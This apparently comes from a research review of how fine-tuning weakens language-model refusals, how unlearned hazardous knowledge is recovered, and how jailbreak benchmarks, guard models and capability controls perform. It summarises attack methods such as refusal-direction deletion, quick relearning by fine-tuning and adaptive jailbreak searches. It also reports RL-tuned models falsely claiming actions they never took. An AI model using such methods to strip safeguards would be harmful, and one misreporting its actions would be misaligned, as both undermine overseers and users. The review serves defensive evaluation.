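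Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, measured accidental damage to safety tuning in five models. They fine-tuned each model separately on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They then sent the fine-tuned models harmful requests from three benchmarks and used a classifier to label the responses. On average, the attack success rate rose from 32.21% to 39.91%.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
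|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| GLM 4 9B | 23.1% | 23.7% |

The three Qwen models account for about 90% of the rise, and GLM hardly changed. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. In samples of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses after fine-tuning, a second judge counted 80 successful attacks in 2,400, or 3.3%, while the main judge's rate was 42.9%. The second judge still found more successes after fine-tuning than before, so the direction of the change is better supported than its size.

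In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise across ten models that developers had adapted for areas such as medicine, finance and the Korean language. The average attack success rate on 1,000 disguised harmful requests was 44.5% for the original models and 53.8% for the adapted ones. Nine of the ten became more vulnerable, by between 2.8 and 32.3 percentage points. The exception was a small Llama model adapted for Russian, whose rate fell from 40.5% to 32.1%. These models are closer to real use than ones made for an experiment, but Behrouzi and colleagues didn't control the training data, and some of it may have been harmful.

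### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

A tuned model refuses some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The publisher's chatbot might refuse to answer "How should I end my own detective story?" If a customer trains it to answer, the training reverses a refusal, even though the answer doesn't give away the novel. The chatbot might learn a narrow exception for people's own stories, or it might become less inclined to refuse anything, including questions about Lord Ashby.

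Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless training weakens safety when it changes the model broadly rather than teaching it a narrow exception. They say this happens only if the model initially refuses many of the training requests and those requests share no superficial feature that makes a narrow exception easy to learn.

Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B tested both conditions, using training sets that paired harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers. In one set, the model initially refused 91% of the requests and had no easy exception to learn. After training on that set, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests. The figure was only 5% after training on a set where the model initially refused 94% of the requests but could learn an easy exception. It was 11% after training on a set with no easy exception where the model initially refused only 33%.

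A second experiment varied only the first condition. Four training sets used the same answers but worded the requests differently, so the model initially refused between 6% and 88% of them, depending on the set. The average harmfulness of its later responses rose steadily across the four sets, from 1.07 to 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 69% and 5% is large.

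The explanation works less well for ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested three models on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, and scored the harmfulness of their answers, with 1 meaning a clear refusal. After training on ordinary harmless instructions, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13. After training on harmless examples chosen by Luxi He and colleagues' method, they averaged between 1.04 and 1.59. These small effects fit the explanation, because tuned models refuse few ordinary requests. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 3.0% of a sample. But the explanation doesn't account for why training on sorting news stories made the Qwen models in the *SafeGene* experiments noticeably less safe, unless they had been refusing to sort many of the stories.

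Wang and colleagues also suggest that harmful and harmless training can change a model in the same way, but the weights offer only slight support for this. In the matrices they examined, the changes from their harmless examples had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with those from one harmful training set, compared with 0.11 for ordinary instructions. The gap widened, to 0.13 against 0.04, when they looked only at the 5% of weights where their examples and ordinary instructions had differed most.

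Reddy and colleagues studied changes to the weights instead of refusals. For each training example, they calculated the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model, and compared it with the gradients of unsafe responses. From a public collection of more than 900,000 examples, they removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack and kept most or all of their general ability. Removing examples that a language model had judged unsafe worked less well, so an example's effect on the weights evidently predicted the damage better than how unsafe it looked. This is compatible with the refusal account, since an example that reverses a refusal can look innocent, but it is unclear whether the two accounts identify the same examples.

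A theorem from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, relates the damage to how far the weights move. Let ε be the largest distance that fine-tuning may move them, and let L be a limit on how steeply the safety loss changes in that region. Then

safety loss after fine-tuning ≤ safety loss before + Lε.

A small change to the weights can therefore do serious damage only where L is large. The accompanying experiments provide little evidence about refusals, because the "alignment" data consisted of general instructions such as summarising and reasoning tasks.

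### Bringing refusals back

Developers can partly restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, and doing so takes little effort. *SafeGene* learns a small set of weight corrections from the difference between a safe model and a version with weakened refusals. Developers can attach these corrections to any fine-tuned model of the same design and adjust only their strength in each layer. This lowered the average attack success rate from 39.91% to 28.44% and left accuracy on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, at 90.12% compared with 90.06%.

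Behrouzi and colleagues located a few groups of neurons in the original models that respond to harmful requests, then retrained those groups in the ten adapted models. The average rate for the adapted models fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. The same kind of training on the original models changed only about 0.4 million of their billions of parameters on average.

Both repairs left the models safer than they had been before anyone fine-tuned them, so the repairs must have added something new, not just reactivated a surviving refusal mechanism. Behrouzi and colleagues' training also cut the original models' rate, from 44.5% to 1.1%. Tests of relearned refusals need the same control as tests of relearned knowledge, which is to put a model that never had safety tuning through the same repair. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, we could infer nothing from the speed about what fine-tuning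 had left behind.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by not training the model further. They took the refusal direction from an original chat model and edited the weights of a fine-tuned version so that harmful requests would push its activations further along that direction. This can work only if the later layers still turn the direction into a refusal.

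The edits worked well in Gemma 2 9B and less evenly in Llama 2 7B. For a Gemma model adapted for finance, the success rate of an automated search for attack strings fell from 66% to 1%, and harmful answers to finance questions fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. For the Llama model adapted for finance, the search's success rate fell only from 62% to 47%. The edits hardly affected harmless requests, with false refusals changing by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points.

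Chhabra and colleagues also looked for what fine-tuning had damaged in a medical version of Llama 2. On harmful requests, the layer they edited wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than it did in the original model. The loss came almost entirely from a weaker signal from earlier layers, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. The rest of the mechanism still responded when the researchers strengthened that signal.

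Adding a chat model's refusal direction to the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which never had safety tuning, also made it refuse most harmful requests. So although the Gemma repair shows that a working path to refusal remained after fine-tuning, some of that path may come from pretraining rather than safety tuning.

*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on harmless tasks made a model less likely to refuse, even though its own weights didn't change. The researchers instead trained a link that passes activations to it from another model. When the receiving model replied to harmful requests, the probability of a refusal at the first token was 0.943 with an untrained link and 0.289 with the trained one. Making the reply start with "Sorry" undid 95% of the link's effect, and a five-token refusal eliminated harmful compliance. The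 receiving model could therefore still refuse, but rewarding helpful answers had made it less likely to begin a refusal. Fine-tuning a model's own weights may have the same effect, but it may also damage the mechanism that produces refusals.

### Recognising harm after refusals are gone

Two models can comply equally often with harmful requests and still differ in whether they recognise the harm. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusals from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. They trained some versions to imitate harmful answers, used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers in others, and deleted the refusal direction from the weights of a third group. All versions scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance.

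The researchers then asked each version whether the same requests broke safety policies and whether a safe assistant should refuse them. After reinforcement learning, the models judged the requests much as the originals did, even though they still answered them. After imitation training, the models mostly failed to identify the harm. Deleting the refusal direction left Llama's judgements almost intact and partly damaged Qwen's. So a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still identify them as harmful, which is consistent with other models having separate features for harm and refusal.

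Imitation training also did the most damage to other abilities, so it may not have targeted that recognition specifically. Llama's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 73.9% to 42.4% after imitation training. It was 69.7% after reinforcement learning and 74.2% after deletion of the refusal direction. A model that does so much worse on easy science questions may also do worse at judging requests.

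Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to reflect on safety before answering, and scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Llama, imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

They conclude that reflection helps after reinforcement learning but has a negligible effect after imitation training. This is true of Qwen, but in Llama harmfulness fell by about the same amount after both, and ended slightly lower after imitation. An instruction to reflect can evidently restore caution even in a model that did badly at judging harm when asked directly.

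As a side effect of reinforcement learning, the models claimed to have completed actions they had no means of taking and invented details about things that don't exist. This complicates any test of dangerous knowledge, because a fully compliant model may be making up its answers. Further training reduced these false claims without making the models refuse harmful requests again.

### The safety gap

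Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure knowledge as well as compliance. They work at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, such as WMDP Bio, and compliance is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the increase in this product when researchers remove a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by deleting the refusal direction. Writing A and C for accuracy and compliance, with 0 for before and 1 for after,

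safety gap = A₁C₁ − A₀C₀.

The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. In both families, the safety gap widened as the models grew. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, reports that larger Llama models answered more of the biology questions correctly, and that removing their safeguards sharply increased compliance without reducing that accuracy.

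If accuracy stays at A throughout, the gap is A(C₁ − C₀), so it can widen even if the safeguards are equally easy to remove. Suppose a small model scores 35% on the questions and a large one 85%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both. The gap is 0.28 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one, only because the large model knows more. Guessing inflates the small model's figure. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing and answered everything would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.25.

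The product also assumes that a model is as accurate on the open-ended requests it answers as on the multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues had no answer key for the open-ended requests, and they explain that publishing one could be dangerous. A model that invents answers, as Kabir and Tiganj's did, would therefore appear more capable than it is.

Dombrowski and colleagues say the comparison helps judge whether safeguards reduce dangerous capabilities or merely suppress them. A wide gap between the two measurements is good evidence that a model kept dangerous knowledge while refusing to use it. But both measurements are taken after the developer's safety tuning, so, like Zhu and colleagues' comparison, they can't detect anything the tuning erased. The toolkit is designed for chat models, and its developers say it may need changes before it can test base models.

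### Knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove

Unlearning tries to erase a model's knowledge, whereas refusal training doesn't, so it is no surprise that knowledge survives refusal training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods on the chat version of Llama 3 8B to make it forget hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six that altered the weights or activations.

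The table gives the accuracy on WMDP Bio of the best version each method produced. Guessing scores about 25%, and the model scored 70% before unlearning. The last column gives scores on a conversation test, where the model originally scored 0.78 out of 1.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best attack on the input | Best attack on weights or activations | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
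| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Random Misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PullBack and Project | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

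Attacks on the weights or activations recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy for every unlearning method except Tamper Attack Resistance. A tester who attacked only the input would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning was especially effective and never took more than 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points. Che and colleagues also tested 65 versions of the models saved at different points in the unlearning. In 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best attack on the input.

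Transfer matrices record only attacks on the input. Even if one model's attacks all fail on another, the second model may still have knowledge that a few training steps would bring out.

Fine-tuning rarely recovered much of the biology knowledge removed by Tamper Attack Resistance, the only method that seemed to work. But the method also left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so the poor relearning may reflect general damage. Such damage doesn't always slow relearning, since fine-tuning restored the biology knowledge after Gradient Difference, which harmed conversation almost as much.

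The fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, and Che and colleagues had no version of Llama that had never learned the material to compare against, so they can't strictly rule out that the model learned some of its answers during the attack. Sixteen steps is very little time for that, though exactly how little depends on how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

### Models that never learned the material

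O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built models that can serve as this control. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full data and the others on data from which they had first filtered out documents related to hazardous biology.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that contained the terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

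The filtered models knew much less hazardous biology than the unfiltered one, and they resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering lasted more than ten times as long under fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining.

That comparison gives a rough value for R, the amount of training needed to relearn something divided by the amount needed to learn it the first time. If we treat resistance to fine-tuning as a measure of the training needed, R is below about 0.1 for the safeguards added after pretraining, which means they had mostly suppressed the knowledge.

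The filtered models also make it less likely that Llama learned its biology from Che and colleagues' attacks. A model that lacked the material withstood thousands of steps, while Llama's scores recovered within 16. The models differ too much for an exact ratio between these step counts. Llama 3 8B was trained on far more text and may pick up new facts faster, and its original score was 70%, compared with about 50% for O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model.

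Filtering may also make first-time learning look harder than it is. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so the filtered models probably missed some ordinary biology as well. They may have needed extra training just to understand the new material. A more precise filter would give a better estimate of R.

The experiment doesn't measure R for refusal training, because none of the models went through a developer's usual chat and safety tuning. Measuring it would require giving the unfiltered model ordinary refusal training, then comparing how quickly it and a filtered model learn to answer the same questions. The other evidence about refusal training suggests that the unfiltered model would learn much faster.

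O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked hazardous knowledge, could still use it when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text, partly protected against this. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information.

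## What this means for testing and releasing models

Undoing a model's refusals takes little training, but an attacker first needs a way to train the model. So whether it is enough to suppress a dangerous ability depends on what access the developer gives people.

### Queries, fine-tuning and weights

Someone who can only send queries has to find an attack on the input, and the developer can watch them try. Suppose each attempt to get the killer's name out of the publisher's chatbot has a 1% chance of success. With unlimited attempts, an attacker will eventually succeed. But suppose the publisher notices one in five of the failed attempts and closes the account each time. The chance of success before the account closes is

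0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2),

or about 5%. The name is still in the weights, but most attackers never reach it. This protection depends on the publisher's control over accounts, since someone who can open 20 of them has about a 63% chance.

Transfer also weakens the protection, because an attacker who has perfected an attack on an open-weight model may succeed on the first try, before the publisher has anything to notice. That one success could do serious harm, because the strongest models Zhu and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy under attack.

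A customer of a fine-tuning service can weaken a model's refusals without writing an attack. Even harmless training examples can do this, so checking customers' data for harmful content doesn't solve the problem. But the developer still runs the fine-tuned copy, so it can test the copy's refusals before giving the customer access, attach a repair such as *SafeGene*'s weight corrections, and screen replies with a separate program that the customer's training didn't change. If those checks work, suppressing harmful abilities without removing them can be enough, because the checks keep the customer from using those abilities even when the copy's own refusals fail.

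Once the weights are public, these protections no longer apply. As Siddiqui and colleagues point out, users can change or bypass any part of the system around an open-weight model. Only one person has to remove the refusals, because anyone can copy the altered weights. The developer of a hosted service can add a better screen later, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

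Developers who release open weights therefore need to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. Siddiqui and colleagues consider controlling the training data the most robust defence, citing O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the pretraining data. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

### Reusing attacks as tests

Software developers use regression testing to check whether past failures recur in each new version. Attacks that broke one model could serve as regression tests for others, but how well this works depends on whether the models' failures are nested, meaning that the attacks that break one model are a subset of those that break another.

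Suppose the publisher offers a strong flagship chatbot and two weaker ones, the mini and the nano. Of 1,000 prompts, 20 break the flagship, 100 break the mini and 300 break the nano. The table uses invented figures to compare nested failures with failures that only partly overlap.

| | Nested | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship's 20 failures that also break the mini | 20 | 12 |
| Flagship's 20 failures that also break the nano | 20 | 15 |
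| Mini's 100 failures that aren't among the flagship's | 80 | 88 |
| Nano's 300 failures that aren't among the flagship's | 280 | 285 |

If the failures are nested, the flagship's 20 attacks are the most efficient regression test for the whole range, because every one of them is known to break all three chatbots. But they are far from a complete test, since the publisher could fix all 20 in the mini and leave 80 other failures in place. Nesting would save more work in testing the flagship, because the publisher could try only the 300 prompts that break the nano and still find every flagship failure. If the failures only overlapped, that shortcut would miss five of the flagship's 20.

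The publisher also has to measure which chatbot is strongest, because size is an unreliable guide. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), larger models within the Llama and Qwen families were much less vulnerable than smaller ones, but Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral didn't fit the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini did well for its size, although this was the least stable result in the study.

In practice, the sets of prompts that break different models overlap heavily, but one set doesn't contain the other, and a new pretraining run usually changes which attack template works best. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. The prompts broke the second model 93% as often as the first. Old attacks are therefore a good check for known weaknesses, but each new pretraining run also needs its own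 search for new ones.

Even a minor model update may need its own safety test. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated it as one.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
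| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the most vulnerable of the three. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker. But a better attacker should also have helped the adaptive search, and its success rate less than doubled, while the success rate for persuasion rose by a factor of 18.

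The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 failed much more often than either Fable model on technical requests such as exploit development, while Fable 5.1 was especially vulnerable on psychological manipulation. Fable 5 had the fewest failures overall but did worst of the three on misinformation, so each of the other models must have resisted some attacks that worked on Fable 5. A developer that tested Fable 5 only with attacks that had worked on Opus 4.8 would probably have missed some of Fable 5's failures.

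### When old attacks stop working

The bottom row of Franco's results shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability. A tester using only fixed disguises would have measured a success rate about 50 times lower than the adaptive search's on Opus 4.8, and about 140 times lower on Fable 5.

Published attacks tend to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 of them on 12 Llama and GPT models and attributes the drop in success rates to better safety training. But developers can read the same papers and train against those particular attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected this, so for *AI Security Leaderboard* they wrote new versions of public attacks instead of copying them word for word. When an old attack fails, the developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that one way of exploiting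 it.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and rewritten using known attacks. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. It rose by about 21 percentage points in the three smaller systems, which implies that it barely changed on average in the five larger ones. Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests.

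These three may still be vulnerable to attack. They may have refused anything written in the style of a known attack, or failed to parse the disguised request. The judge may also have misread unusual replies. Maple and colleagues say their results don't distinguish between these explanations. In their tests, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0–14.9% for attacks that mainly alter the text's surface, such as encodings. Some systems may have been unable to decode the altered requests.

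The judge flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a hand-labelled set as unsafe. It flagged a smaller share of all responses in the full benchmark, so its false alarm rate must vary a great deal between sets of responses. If that rate is lower on disguised requests than on plain ones, a system could appear safer under attack without behaving any differently.

To help separate the explanations, the publisher could put harmless questions, such as how long the novel is, into the same disguises. If the chatbot refuses those as well, it is reacting to the disguise, and a new disguise might get past it. If it replies with nonsense, it hasn't understood the question, and the same attack could start working on a more capable successor. Maple and colleagues are considering separate tests for refusals triggered by the attack's style and refusals triggered by its content.

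### A split between developers

The *AI Security Leaderboard* compares hosted services from four companies. Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, tested them in June and July 2026 on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They built 1,000 attacks by combining 67 known techniques at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

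| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The previous Claude and GPT models the team tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal attacks. The gap between the two pairs of developers is far too large to come from judging errors, since the automatic judges counted only 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks as successes in a check against human labels.

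The zeros don't rule out universal attacks. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be, which is hundreds of thousands out of more than 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they expect to do better against strong defences. Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 5.02% of requests to Fable 5. That result is compatible with the zeros because Franco's search tailored an attack to each request, whereas the leaderboard counts only attacks that work on most requests in a subject area.

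Safety improved unevenly between two versions of Grok. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subject areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer that retested only biology would have concluded that the new version was safer.

These scores measure complete services, including any defences the provider runs around the model. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Fable 5's scores of zero are therefore not evidence that its weights lack dangerous knowledge, or that the model would refuse as reliably without those layers.

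### Safeguards outside the model

A model's refusals and its knowledge share the same weights, so an attack that gets past the refusals also gets the answer unless something else stops it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of attacks and a separate program catches 90% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of attacks succeed. But if every attack that gets past the chatbot also gets past the program, the program adds no protection and 5% succeed.

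Developers therefore benefit from layers of defense that work in different ways. Timm and colleagues recommend filters on requests and replies, monitoring of the model's private reasoning, and classifiers that read its activations. A user can ask for a reply in a form that a text filter can't read, but the model doesn't have to use that form in its private reasoning.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes using transfer as a defence. Before a request reaches the large model, a tiny one with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 draft replies. A guard model, a language model trained to detect harmful content, labels each draft as safe or unsafe. If more than 15% are labelled unsafe, the system blocks the request. Nobody sees the drafts, so it doesn't matter that the tiny model lacks the knowledge to give useful answers.

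This works only if attacks on the large model also affect the tiny one, but they don't have to work every time. If each draft independently has a 40% chance of being unsafe, the system will block the request about 98% of the time, but if the chance is 10%, it will block the request only about 13% of the time.

How often attacks transferred depended on how they were made. Attacks from GCG, a search that uses the model's gradients, transferred to the small models at rates of up to 88%. Most rates for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, were below 20%, and its attacks developed on Phi-3-medium hardly transferred at all. Part of this difference may come from the study's formula for the rates, which also counts attacks that had failed on the large model. But screening also helped more against GCG. Compared with a guard that read only the request, using drafts from the 125-million-parameter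 model reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG and 7.74% for AutoDAN.

The system let through 98% of harmless requests, the same rate as the guard without drafts. But those requests were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, and false alarms are more likely on harmless questions about dangerous subjects. According to the study, attackers would struggle to design prompts that fool the large model but not the tiny one, because the two divide text into different tokens. The study includes no test of this, and people writing attacks by hand wouldn't face that obstacle.

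Developers may also be able to reuse a defence from one model on another. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared the replies of 79 models and placed models with similar replies close together on a map. They defended models by putting one example of a refused request in front of every prompt. They found the best example for each of 23 models, then gave other models the example that worked best for their nearest neighbour on the map.

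Borrowing an example from a model that behaves similarly reduced attack success by about two percentage points more than borrowing one from the same company's models. Three well-chosen models could supply examples for the whole group. The gain is small, and Helm and colleagues measured it only by keyword matching. They also tested only this one kind of defence, so similar behaviour may not be a good guide to which models can share filters or safety training.

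The map could also predict a new model's vulnerability from a handful of test prompts. With 50 prompts, the prediction relied mostly on the model's own results, so the map was most useful when testers could run only about five. Because the map predicts how often attacks succeed but not which ones, it can't replace a search for a new model's particular weaknesses.

### Guard models can fail too

Fine-tuning can also damage the safety training of guard models. A company might fine-tune a guard on medical conversations, for example, so it handles a hospital's questions better. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions, then gave them 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. In LlamaGuard 3, the activations for harmful and harmless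 prompts became harder to tell apart, but the change was smaller than in Granite Guardian.

WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, out of only 20 prompts. Keyword matching for refusals also tests a guard model only indirectly, because guard models are meant to label requests rather than refuse them.

Granite Guardian's result looks like general damage. The model produced incoherent text rather than complying with harmful requests, and the average distance between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to zero. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guards are especially fragile because they concentrate their safety knowledge in a few directions. This result is weak evidence for that explanation, since the model lost much more than safety. The cause makes little difference to a company using the guard, though, because the guard no longer provides protection.

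Hossain and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising changes along the directions that had separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning. A company could also leave the guard unchanged when it fine-tunes the main model, or at least repeat the guard's safety tests after every update.

### Capability control as a separate goal

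Developers usually treat refusal as part of alignment, the effort to make a model follow people's intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that capability control should be a goal of its own, with hard limits on what a system may do. Alignment depends on context, because a question that is appropriate in a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Under capability control, detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal would be off limits whatever the reason for asking.

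Developers could pursue this goal by controlling the training data, changing the weights, or adding safeguards around the finished system. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining all three because each fails in a different way.

Separating the goals would also make test results easier to interpret. A refusal rate reasonably measures how a model responds to requests, but a developer that claims to have removed an ability needs other evidence, such as slow relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to certify that an ability is absent. Their definition of capability control includes both inhibiting an ability and erasing it, so a developer that adopts this goal would still have to specify which it had achieved.

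Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model would need separate limits, because a model that judges by context can always encounter someone who misrepresents it. One objection to removing knowledge from large models is that it is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making an ability expensive to recover would stop most realistic attackers. This argument is stronger for hosted models than for open weights, where one well-funded attacker can recover the ability and share the result with everyone else.

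Hard limits also have drawbacks. Filtering the training data works only if the developer finds nearly all the relevant documents, and a mistake may mean retraining the model from scratch. Training a model to withstand attempts to restore an ability takes a lot of computing power, and the protection can fail when attackers change minor settings. Safeguards around the model delay its replies. Siddiqui and colleagues also suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment. They cite models' refusals of harmless requests as evidence, but haven't tested the idea.

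The hardest drawback to avoid is the loss of legitimate uses, since vaccine developers need much of the virology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A hard limit moves the judgement about where useful virology ends from the model to the developer. The method determines how easily the developer can make exceptions. A hosted service could switch off a filter for a vetted vaccine laboratory, but a model that never learned the virology would need more training, or the missing material in its prompt, before it could help.
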